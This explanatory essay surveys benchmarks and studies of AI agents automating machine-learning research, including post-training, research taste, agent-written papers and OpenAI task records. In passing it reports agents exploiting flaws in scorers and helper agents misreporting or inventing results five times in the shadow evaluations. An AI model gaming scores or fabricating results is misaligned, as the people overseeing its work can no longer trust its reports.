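In March 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The companies' own post-trained versions of the four models averaged 51.1%, and the untrained versions averaged 7.5%. But an untrained model given a few worked examples in its prompt averaged 18.1%, so part of the agents' gain may have come from teaching the models the expected format.

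Newer agents do much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives these results for one of the base models, Qwen3-4B, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Trained by Claude Opus 4.8 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 0.0 | 93.5 | 47.0 | 84.0 |
| School mathematics | 21.1 | 75.0 | 51.5 | 82.2 |
| Programming | 6.1 | 56.1 | 29.0 | 70.1 |
| Advanced science | 4.9 | 30.5 | 27.7 | 33.3 |
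| Health advice | 0.0 | 27.5 | 32.6 | 29.6 |
| Arena-Hard (judged by a model) | 0.4 | 13.6 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| Weighted average of seven | 4.5 | 36.5 | 30.8 | 44.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed about 79% of the gap between the untrained and official versions. GPT-5.5, the previous OpenAI model in the comparison, averaged 27.5% and closed about 57% of it.

However, the agents had the important advantage of training a separate copy of the model for each benchmark, while the official version is one model that has to do everything. Rank and colleagues found agents beating official models on single tests, such as function calling, where an agent's version of Google's Gemma-3-4B scored 89% and the official version scored 67%. PostTrainBench does not require agents to combine those gains in one model, which Lambert considers the hardest part of the job. But the agents also had far less computing power, since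 official post-training can take thousands of hours on a graphics processor.

Companies can also train agents directly on this kind of research, because it has a score. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to produce many post-training tasks for an agent to practise on, though the agent would still be learning to raise scores that someone else chose.

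### Whether an invented method works elsewhere

Karpathy's loop can keep any change that works in one set-up. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could invent methods that work in several set-ups. The benchmark has 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning, including language models, robotics, computer vision and weather prediction. In each task, the agent has to design a better version of one component, such as an optimizer or the formula for measuring a model's errors.

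The agent gets working code for at least three methods designed by people, including the strongest one the team could reproduce. It may edit only the component in question and cannot search the web. Where it can change the model itself, the number of parameters is capped. Without that cap, some agents beat the human methods just by making the model bigger.

Lyu and colleagues test every submission in at least three settings, which may differ in dataset, environment or model size. Running every experiment at full size would cost too much, so they shrank some, but only when the human methods still ranked in their published order at the smaller size. This check is sensible, but it can't guarantee that a new method will keep its advantage in a much larger model.

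For measures with a known maximum, such as accuracy, the score is

*s* = ((*x* − *x*(worst)) / (*x*(max) − *x*(worst)))^*γ*

Here *x* is the new method's result, *x*(worst) is that of the worst human method, and *γ* is set so that the best human method scores 0.5. If the human methods range from 60% to 80% accuracy, *γ* is 1 and a new method with 90% accuracy scores 0.75. A method's task score is the geometric mean of its scores across settings, so it can't make up for failing in one setting by excelling in the others. For example, a method that scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.05 in three settings gets a task score of 0.32.

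Each agent had at most 20 actions, including three test runs. On a scale of 0 to 100, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 36.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 34.9 and GPT-5.4 27.8, while the best human methods averaged 42.6. The human average is below 50 because different methods do best in different settings. An agent could have scored about 42.6 by submitting the best method it had been given, so trying to invent a better one usually lowered its score.

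Some agents outscored the human methods in individual areas, which the averages don't show. Opus 4.6 beat the human methods by 50.1 to 41.3 in optimization and theory, and by 45.6 to 41.7 in robotics. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8 to their 43.7 in language models. But experts who examined the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of methods they had seen. The agents rarely introduced new components and seldom explained why those components should help.

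These scores date from May 2026, and several models have come out since. Three test runs is also very few compared with the hundreds in autoresearch. When Lyu and colleagues allowed more attempts, scores rose on the easier tasks but soon levelled off. On a harder deep-learning task, they stayed below the best human method's score.

### How the loops go wrong

An agent that keeps the best of many noisy scores will overestimate its progress. Suppose it tries 150 methods that are all equally good, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best score will be about 5 points above the average. Retesting the winner exposes this kind of luck.

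Agents don't always detect when the score they are trying to improve is random. In one version of the loop, Saponati replaced the real score with a random number around a fixed value, with a standard deviation of 0.02. None of the three models detected that the score was unrelated to their work. Each run had room for about 50 experiments, and the best of 50 such numbers would on average be about 0.045 better than the fixed value. That is more than Recursive's improvement on Karpathy's task, although scores on that task vary much less.

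Repeating a test does not help if a method exploits something peculiar to that test. Lyu and colleagues showed two automated search systems only two of the three settings in some MLS-Bench tasks. Scores on the visible settings held steady or rose, while scores on the hidden one fell. In contrast, most ordinary agents, especially the stronger ones, narrowed the gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar settings as they revised their methods. The risk of overfitting therefore grows the harder a system pursues a narrow score, and testing in more settings can reduce it.

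Agents also exploit flaws in the scorer, raising the number without achieving the goal behind it.

Even when the score is sound, an agent can drift into small refinements. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* describes agents that keep adjusting whatever raises the score and stop examining the ideas the experiments were meant to test. Suppose an agent sets out to learn whether a robot gets lost because its memory is too short. It could spend a week raising the robot's success rate by adjusting the learning rate and never answer the question.

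The paper's remedy is to have the system write its prediction on a record card before every experiment, with no way to change it afterwards. In the paper's robot navigation project, the system found a bottleneck that people had overlooked and disproved one of its own hypotheses. However, it based its subjective judgements on a stored description of the user's research taste, so a person still supplied much of the direction.

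Giving agents different starting points can also help. In the weak-to-strong project, agents that chose their own directions soon settled on a few, such as having the strong model learn from its own answers. Assigning each agent a different direction prevented this and produced a better final score. But Chen and colleagues found no link between the variety of the agents' ideas and their results. For flattery, 98% of the methods used the same basic approach, and scores still kept rising. Variety probably matters less when the literature already contains an approach that works.

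### What a high score shows about designing experiments

An agent could get a high score by trying very many changes, without being good at designing experiments. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) provides the best evidence on whether agents do this. The company ran 18 models for up to eight days at a time, without internet access. The models' task was to reduce the number of training steps a small language model needs to reach a fixed loss. The starting recipe took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600.

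Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54%, GPT-5.6 Sol 36% and GPT-5.5 8%. The order barely changed when Prime Intellect compared the models after the same number of experiments instead of the same number of hours, so the best models were not ahead just because they ran more experiments.

Almost all the models found the same promising changes, and none invented a fundamentally new method. They differed in how they tested those changes. Weaker models abandoned an idea after one unlucky run, or after a crash caused by their own bug. Stronger models repeated tests with borderline results, went back to rejected ideas when the recipe had changed, and removed earlier improvements that no longer helped. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together.

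Some agents found a way to measure small effects with less compute. Training results vary a good deal with different random starting numbers. In 42 of about 100 runs, the agent found that results also vary slightly when training is repeated with the same starting numbers, a fact Prime Intellect had deliberately not mentioned. This variation is much smaller, so an agent that knows about it can compare two recipes from the same starting numbers and detect a smaller improvement with the same compute.

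A high score on this task is therefore evidence of skill at running and interpreting experiments. The models' exact ranking is less certain, because two runs by the same model were about 54 steps apart after a day, and Prime Intellect continued only the most promising run for each model.

The weak-to-strong project supports the same conclusion. In early trials, agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and full training. When they could organise their own work, they first ran a small test of the assumption behind an idea and ran full training only if the assumption held.

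Lyu and colleagues allowed agents fewer experiments. On five tasks in language-model pretraining, agents normally had three runs of a model with 345 million parameters. In a second version, they could use the computing power for the first two runs however they liked, on models as small as 51 million parameters. It was enough for two full-size runs, as before, or about 13 runs of the smallest model with the same amount of training text per run.

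Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of the budget. Claude Opus 4.6 used much more and did worse. The agents now had to decide which small experiments would be informative about the larger model, which is much closer to what a frontier company has to do. Five tasks is a small sample, and Fable 5's careful experiments suggest that newer models would do better. But a high score in a loop where tests take little compute and can be repeated doesn't show that a model can choose the right experiments when it can run only a few.

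## How well AI chooses which experiment to run

Agents at frontier companies can write and start an experiment with very little human time, but every run still takes computing power. When a company is already using all its computing power, it can learn faster only by making its experiments use less of it or by choosing better experiments.

A simple calculation shows what better choices are worth. Suppose a fraction *p* of a team's ideas would work. The team considers its ideas two at a time and tests only one of each pair. When exactly one of the two would work, whoever does the picking chooses it with probability *q*. The share of tests that succeed is then

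*p*′ = *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*q*

If one idea in ten works, picking at random gives a 10% success rate. Suppose a picker instead chooses between two ideas and, when only one works, chooses it 60% of the time. The success rate rises to 11.8%, the same gain as from 18% more computing power. At 77% accuracy, it rises to 14.9%, equivalent to 49% more computing power. Writing down ideas takes little effort, so a team could run a knockout among eight and test only the winner. If the picker stays equally accurate in all three rounds, the success rate is about 16% at 60% accuracy and 31% at 77%.

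Choosing experiments well matters less when each one takes few resources, as it did for Chen and colleagues' agents, and most when a company has the resources for only a few.

*TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure research taste, divides it into two skills. Strategic taste is choosing a good problem and noticing which odd results are worth investigating, while tactical taste is designing experiments that answer the question and interpreting their results. A model could have one skill without the other, and most tests measure only one.

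### Anthropic's next-step test

Anthropic tested how well Claude models choose the next step in research. It used sessions from January to March 2026 in which its own researchers were using Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a point where the researcher took a direction that led the work off course before it recovered. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

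Anthropic used 129 of these moments. The judge preferred the proposal from Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. It preferred the proposal from Claude Mythos Preview, the company's best model in April 2026, 64% of the time. Both percentages have a margin of error of 8 to 9 points, so the improvement is probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger than 13 points.

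Anthropic says that this is not a like-for-like comparison of human and model judgement, because it deliberately picked moments where the researcher could have done better. That selection greatly raises the model's win rate. Suppose every decision has one good option and one bad one, and the researcher and the model each pick the good one 70% of the time, independently of each other. If the judge splits ties evenly, the model wins 85% of the time when the researcher chose badly, 35% of the time when the researcher chose well, and half the time overall. Even a model with worse judgement than the researcher could easily win 64% of the time at the researcher's known mistakes.

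Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong. There the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If *f* is the share of decisions that are detours and the rest are strong moves, Mythos Preview's overall win rate is

0.64*f* + 0.20(1 − *f*)

This is above 50% only if *f* is greater than 0.30/0.44, or about 68%. So at face value, the model would choose better overall only if researchers were about to take a detour in more than two-thirds of their decisions. If they were about to take one in a fifth of their decisions, the model would make the better choice about 29% of the time.

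The threshold is approximate because Anthropic reports the 20% for its models combined. If Mythos Preview alone had won 30% of those moments, the threshold would fall to 59%. Also, many decisions are neither detours nor strong moves, and nobody has tested the models on those.

A model that won only 29% of the time could still improve 29% of decisions if a researcher could always tell which of two suggestions was better. But the judge had seen how the session ended, and a researcher has to decide before knowing that.

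As the judge, Claude may also favour reasoning like its own. Anthropic ran the 127 strong moments partly to check for this. The low win rate rules out a judge that always prefers Claude, though a smaller bias could remain. The judge also knew what followed from the researcher's move but had to imagine what would have followed from the model's. This could favour the model, because crashes and baffling results only show up when someone actually takes the step. On the other hand, the researchers may have made some of their strong moves using knowledge from earlier projects or conversations that the models never saw.

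For all these decisions, someone had already chosen the goal of the investigation. Anthropic reports that Claude still has large gaps in judgement when it has to choose goals itself.

### METR's judgement tasks

METR tested something closer to choosing a goal by having models design new evaluations for its own research, which its staff then scored. This takes strategic taste, because a well-built evaluation is of little use if it measures something nobody needs to know. The test was one of the tasks calling for judgement that METR added when it updated its measurements of what AI can do in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

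Press accounts of the result seem to conflict. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that none of the designs was good enough for METR to use. Most likely, a design can barely reach an acceptable standard and still not be one that METR would choose to build. Neither account explains where METR set the bar, so it is hard to tell how close the models are to being useful. It is clearer that they are improving, since they went from obvious failure to a marginal pass within a year.

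In June, METR had found a related weakness in Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some hard software tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, but on a more open-ended research task it judged poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR called that model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1, but only on verifiable tasks.

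METR's other judgement task was scoring philosophical arguments, at which models did worse than people. The task probably used LMCA, the collection of expert-rated arguments that Todd cites, because METR had used LMCA to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 two months earlier. Each item pairs a short text defending a position with an argument against it. Experts rate how strong, central, correct and clear the argument is and give it an overall score. According to Epoch AI, a model's result is the correlation between its overall scores and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Experts disagree somewhat, so even an ideal judge would get only about 85.

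*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) includes an argument that claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. An objector replies that the premise about Aunt Dahlia's belief already contains an "ought". Experts rated this objection almost worthless, because a report of what someone believes is a factual claim. The moral content enters with the premise that all her beliefs are true. Claude Opus 4 gave the objection 0.9 out of 1 for strength and full marks for correctness. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches the wrong conclusion without thinking much. A model reviewing a research plan could make the same mistake by accepting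 a criticism that sounds familiar without checking whether it applies.

Models have since improved. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026), by many of the same researchers, combines LMCA with a test of whether a model's opinions are consistent and multiple-choice questions on decision theory (the study of how to make rational choices). Claude Opus 5 scored 73.6 in August, against an estimated ceiling of about 91, and scores have risen in a roughly straight line since late 2024. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the decision-theory questions correctly, while the best models remained well below the ceiling on LMCA. This suggests that a model can know a subject well enough to answer questions about it without being equally good at judging arguments. The researchers loosely expect LMCA scores to start levelling off near the ceiling around August 2027, somewhat before Todd expects models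 to match the experts, in the first half of 2028.

LMCA has weaknesses as a measure of judgement. Emery Cooper rated nearly all the arguments, so a model is partly learning to agree with one person. Cooper and colleagues also warn that a model could score well by recognising the style of an argument, because long arguments they wrote themselves were almost always strong and arguments written by models were disproportionately weak.

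### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests a decision much closer to the one a research manager makes. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, based on questions such as why a defence that does well on tests keeps failing against new attacks. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher strongly and confidently preferred one proposal to the other.

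Other researchers agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and every other frontier model was statistically indistinguishable from chance. With only 92 pairs, Fable 5's score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Claude Opus 5 led the index of conceptual reasoning but scored near chance here, so its skill at judging philosophical arguments did not clearly carry over to judging research proposals.

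The human figure also calls for caution, because it comes from pairs chosen for a large difference in quality. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. One researcher's opinion is therefore a poor guide to most choices between proposals, though the researchers weren't necessarily guessing. Two people who are each right 62% of the time, and who make mistakes independently, would agree on 53% of pairs. Baig and colleagues examined six combinations of confidence and discussion and found clear agreement in only one, strong confidence after discussion, where agreement was 68%.

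Some of the models' errors came from biases that have little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the original question, although their instructions discouraged this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 points, but there were only 18 such pairs, so this is a difference of about three pairs. These faults seem easier to fix than a lack of scientific insight. More thinking also helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at low effort and 60% at maximum effort.

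If the experts were right about which proposals would work, the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers would be the gap between 60% and 77% in the calculation above. However, nobody carried out the proposals, so the benchmark measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. All the proposals also came from one model, and choosing between several similar plans may be harder than choosing between a good plan and a bad one.

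*TastyBench* avoided expert ratings by using citations. Its developers started with 200 papers on reinforcement learning for language models, published between January and March 2024, and kept the 38 that proposed methods for improving mathematics, coding or reasoning. For each one they fitted a line to its citations over the first 15 months:

citations after *t* months = *a* + *bt*

The slope *b* is the paper's citation velocity. A language model reduced each abstract to its central idea, leaving out the results. Other models then compared the ideas two at a time and chose which one a researcher should pursue. The developers turned these choices into a ranking and measured its correlation with the ranking by citation velocity.

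Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, even when explicitly told to predict citations. Adding summaries of 300 to 400 words, available for 25 of the papers, did not help much. Some of these papers may have been in the models' training data, which should have made the task easier. For comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 when given each paper's full introduction and methods, which often hint at the results. With 38 papers, a correlation below about 0.32 could be due to chance.

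No people took the test, so it can't show whether the models were worse than researchers. *TastyBench* concludes only that they were not superhuman. Citations also depend on how famous the authors are and how much computing power they had. Every paper in the set had at least 20 citations, so the test can't show whether a model recognises a dead end, which is an important part of research judgement. The models are now about a year old.

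A more recent benchmark, TastEval, directly measures how much computing power a model uses. As Todd describes it, a model has to design experiments to find the best way of achieving some outcome, such as fine-tuning another model for a particular task. A model with better research taste reaches the same performance with less computing power. Todd reports that progress on TastEval sped up around the start of 2026, and he cites this in response to people who say AI lacks research taste.

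TastEval is good evidence that tactical taste is improving, because it doesn't rely on guesses about which experiments were worthwhile. But it can be scored only because someone has already chosen the outcome to aim for. The results for strategic taste are much weaker. Most models score near chance on TASTE, and the best result in designing evaluations for METR was a marginal pass. Part of that difference may come from the tests, since progress is harder to detect when the experts who set the standard often disagree.

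### Training research judgement directly

A company can also train a model on past research decisions, provided it knows how they turned out.

Models can learn from published experiments to predict which research ideas will work better. In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers and trained GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 pairs to predict which method would score higher on benchmarks. They also gave it a tool for searching earlier papers. The system was right 77% of the time on pairs published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, while off-the-shelf models such as o3 did no better than chance. On a set of pairs about language processing, the system was right 64% of the time and human experts 49%, which is about what guessing would give.

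The system's accuracy fell to about 64% when Wen and colleagues tested it on unpublished ideas, including some written by AI. For a team whose ideas work one time in ten, that accuracy helps about as much as having 25% more computing power, roughly half the benefit of 77% accuracy. The gain is still useful if reading two proposals takes almost no resources compared with testing them.

Citations provide far more examples. Scientific Judge, a model from 2026, learned to pick the more cited of two papers from the same field and period. Its developers reported that the skill carried over to later papers and to fields it had not trained on. They then used it as a reward model to train another model to propose ideas. The reported result is encouraging, but the test still used citations, so a model that had only learned what researchers find fashionable would also pass.

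Ratings of ideas that nobody has tried can mislead in another way. When reviewers compared written ideas, they found a language model's more novel than experts'. In 2025, Chenglei Si and colleagues randomly assigned ideas from both sources to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out. Reviewers then scored the finished work without knowing where the idea had come from. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas, and the experts' ideas scored higher on many measures. A model trained on the earlier scores would therefore have learned to write proposals that look better than they are. The same could happen to a model trained to match the preferences in TASTE.

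Scores given after a project is finished are better training material, but they take a lot of labor to produce. Si and colleagues' 43 projects took more than 4,300 hours of skilled work, while Wen and colleagues used about 6,000 pairs to train their system. Agents can now do much of that work faster, which should make such scores easier to produce where the experiments are small.

Showing a model a few examples of good judgement takes even fewer resources. Baig and colleagues tried this by putting researchers' past preferences in the prompt, which helped some models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, but not others, such as Claude Opus 5. The models' explanations showed that they often relied on crude shortcuts, such as noting which techniques a particular researcher liked. Such a shortcut fails when a different researcher does the scoring or a proposal uses a technique that isn't among the examples.

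The companies' own records may be the best source of training data, since a large company produces many sessions like those in Anthropic's test every day. But the records show results only for the options that researchers chose, and a model trained on them would learn most about choices like those the company has already made. For example, language-modelling research up to 2016 included many successes with LSTMs, so a model trained on it would have had little basis for recommending the Transformer.

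## How AI does on whole research projects and real laboratory work

Tests of research judgement usually isolate one decision. In a whole project, an agent has to make many decisions in a row, notice when its plan has failed and judge when the work is finished. It could run every experiment competently but waste time on the wrong ones.

### Shadowing two unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on projects of this size. They gave an agent the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, then asked the researchers who wrote the paper to grade the result as they would a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent cannot look up the answer or remember it from training, and the graders have already spent months on the same question.

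Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The Personas paper is about the characters that language models adopt in their answers, and how well people can control them. The TabPFN paper is about detecting when a model like TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables of data, receives data unlike the examples it was given. The authors wrote out the questions without hinting at promising approaches.

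The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had $3,000 to spend on model use, a smaller budget for graphics processors, its own computer and full web access. Each agent could also start helper agents and send its drafts to AI reviewers. The agents originally had five days, but Kirgis and colleagues added a sixth when the agents handed in papers that their own AI reviewers had rated "Weak Reject". People also fixed a software bug and asked for a more readable rewrite, but they gave no advice on the research.

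The authors rejected both papers:

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent traced the crashes to a missing directory. Nine of the eleven study collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The same group's median estimate of the chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30%.

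The agents' early ideas were also good. Both authors said the first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches, and the literature reviews impressed them. The Personas agent produced one minor result that interested its grader. Training a model on narrowly harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, but the agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect. The projects failed later, when the first experiments gave disappointing results.

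### Five ways the projects failed

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures. One was poor judgement of how much evidence a publishable claim needs. The TabPFN agent designed six statistics, computed from the model's internal workings, to detect unfamiliar data. When none of them helped, it concluded that the model's internals offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because the failure of six statistics is weak evidence that all others would fail.

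The agents also responded unimaginatively to criticism. Their AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, such as hand-picked examples. The agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims until the paper was honest but dull, whereas a researcher might have built a stronger test of the same idea. David Africa, who graded the Personas paper, noticed that each hypothesis the agent turned to was narrower and less interesting than the last.

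The agents rarely abandoned an approach that wasn't working. The TabPFN agent had rejected all six of its approaches within fourteen hours. It then spent about 130 hours writing and defending a paper about their failure, and never looked for a seventh. It could have given the problem to a helper agent that hadn't seen the failed attempts, but it used its helpers for other things. The set-up may have encouraged this, because the agent had to hand in a paper and could not report that it had found nothing worth publishing.

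Both agents managed their time and money badly. The Personas agent had set aside 42 hours to explore three methods. It got some positive results from the first, dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. It spent only $1,130 of its $3,000 budget. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents have a poor sense of how much they can do in an hour because they learned about work from text written by people, who can't revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon.

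Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit by running onto a tenth page, so NeurIPS would have rejected them unread. One agent never used the review the team had bought for it from the strongest reviewing tool.

The last two failures may be the easiest to fix, since ordinary software can track time or count pages. The other three are closer to what Lambert means by judgement, but Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about the cause. Some see a lack of creativity, while others see faulty reasoning or an agent that sticks too closely to its first idea.

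The agents didn't cheat, although most collaborators had expected them to pick favourable results. They dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted those claims. Helper agents misreported or invented results five times, and the main agent caught all five cases.

### Another model, and how far to trust the result

To check whether the software around the model was to blame, the team repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own software for running agents. This time a program restarted the agent whenever it stopped early. The new agent had the opposite budget problem, spending its $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. Most of the money went on testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. The agent did find a real dataset in which the data changed to something unfamiliar, whereas the earlier agent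 had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. But like the earlier agent, it made no new contribution, and its experiments were too small.

Attempts to improve the set-up had mixed results. Trial runs without extended reasoning were clearly worse. The team also asked Claude Fable 5 to read the logs of the failed trials and redesign the instructions and tools. It made much the same mistake it was supposed to correct, making sweeping changes based on single examples.

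There are good reasons not to take the exact grades too seriously. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. They co-authored the study, some of whose leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. These concerns cast less doubt on the rejections, because the AI reviewers found many of the same faults and both papers would have been rejected for breaking the page limit alone.

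The original authors had much more time and computing power than the agents. But each agent had to answer only one of the questions in its paper, with a budget that the authors thought sufficient, and the Claude agents left most of their model budget unspent.

The age of the models matters more. When Kirgis and colleagues published in July 2026, they had not been able to test Anthropic's strongest models, partly because the company had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. They planned further runs on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Prime Intellect's experiments, in which Fable 5 repeated borderline tests and returned to ideas it had rejected, give some reason to expect better results. But Fable 5 had a reliable number to guide it in those experiments, which the shadow agents lacked.

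Their AI reviews might serve as a substitute. The agents' own reviewers never recommended acceptance in some fifteen rounds. If a model can recognise bad research more reliably than it can produce good research, a company could use the reviews as a reward for reinforcement learning. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record. One of the outside tools, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended acceptance all four times the agents used it, so using its reviews as the reward would have rewarded an agent for writing these bad papers.

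### AI-written papers in blind review

Other teams have sent AI-written papers to conferences, where the reviewers don't know who wrote them. In 2025 Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a workshop at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. One scored above the threshold for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand. The same year, the company Intology reported that a paper by its system Zochi had been accepted into the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. People had helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

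These systems ran on older models than the shadow agents did, yet got better verdicts. This may be partly because they had more freedom over what to study. A system that chooses its own topic can pick one it is able to finish, while the shadow agents had to answer a question that other people thought worth months of work.

Luck is another possible reason. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent a set of papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about one paper in four, and a rerun would have rejected roughly half of the accepted papers. If each committee accepted 25 of 100 papers, the second would keep 12 or 13 of the first's choices, compared with about six if it chose at random. Reviewers therefore have some ability to identify better papers, but a single acceptance is an unreliable sign of quality.

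A company can also try many times, because an AI system can easily produce another paper. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions give an 88% chance of at least one success. If the company announced that success without disclosing the other 19 submissions, readers could not tell how often the system fails. Blind review is useful for checking that a paper can pass as competent work, but much less useful for measuring how often an agent can answer a given research question.

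### What happens to the tasks researchers hand over

Researchers at AI companies usually give agents individual tasks from their work, and rarely a whole paper to write. OpenAI has published two sets of figures on how well agents do such tasks.

OpenAI's September figures come from a model that read records of agents' work, judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long it would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July for both short and long tasks. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably removed much of the work that is hard to check. The figures are therefore better evidence of how well agents build and run experiments than of how well they decide which ones to run.

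OpenAI found that humans intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. It is unclear whether they made corrections without which the task would have failed, or only answered questions that the agent could have settled itself.

There were also signs that AI was helping researchers. Several OpenAI teams held regular sessions where researchers could bring broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical support also declined, and the questions apparently didn't move to another channel run by people.

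OpenAI's November report counted tasks that agents finished with no human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, from March to October, unaided success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assigned. The figures overstate the models' improvement if researchers learned which tasks to keep for themselves, and understate it if they grew more ambitious.

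Agents have a high success rate at monitoring training runs but a low one at writing inference code. Task length could explain part of this gap, since checking a training run is often a short task.

Differences between the tasks help explain why agents could do six days of engineering alone in the shadow evaluations despite these rates. The shadow agents could retry until something worked, wrote most of their code from scratch, and could choose experiments they knew how to carry out. An agent adding a feature to OpenAI's own software has to fit it into a large system that other people rely on.

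In a survey of 101 OpenAI researchers, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the agents. The smaller figure for computing power is what one would expect if it had become scarcer than staff, though the trade was hypothetical.

Agents also seem to have increased the amount of code much more than the number of experiments. In a LessWrong comment, *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) reads OpenAI's charts as showing that code per contributor grew roughly eightfold, while experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. A shortage of computing power would explain this, as would larger experiments or code that nobody needed.

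The researchers still complained about agents' judgement and about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Interviewees said the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development had come from people. They said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. These are recollections about a sample of ideas, and helping to generate an insight could mean anything from proposing it to running the experiment that revealed it. But the accounts are a more direct sign of AI contributing to research direction than any count of tokens or code.

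### Why benchmark horizons are so much longer

METR's time horizons make AI look much more capable than OpenAI's task records do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, which is how long a task takes a person when an AI has a 50% chance of completing it. According to Faisal's account of METR's November update, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year, and GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

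Estimates of the longest time horizons are uncertain because METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long people would need for them (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update added longer tasks, but according to its title, capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

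OpenAI's rates can be turned into rough horizons for comparison. A common way to describe how success falls with length is

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *H*)^*k*)

where *t* is the time a person would need, *H* is the 50% horizon and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Treating the two groups of tasks as typically 2.8 and 5.7 hours long gives two equations for each month, enough to find *H* and *k*:

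| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success, 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
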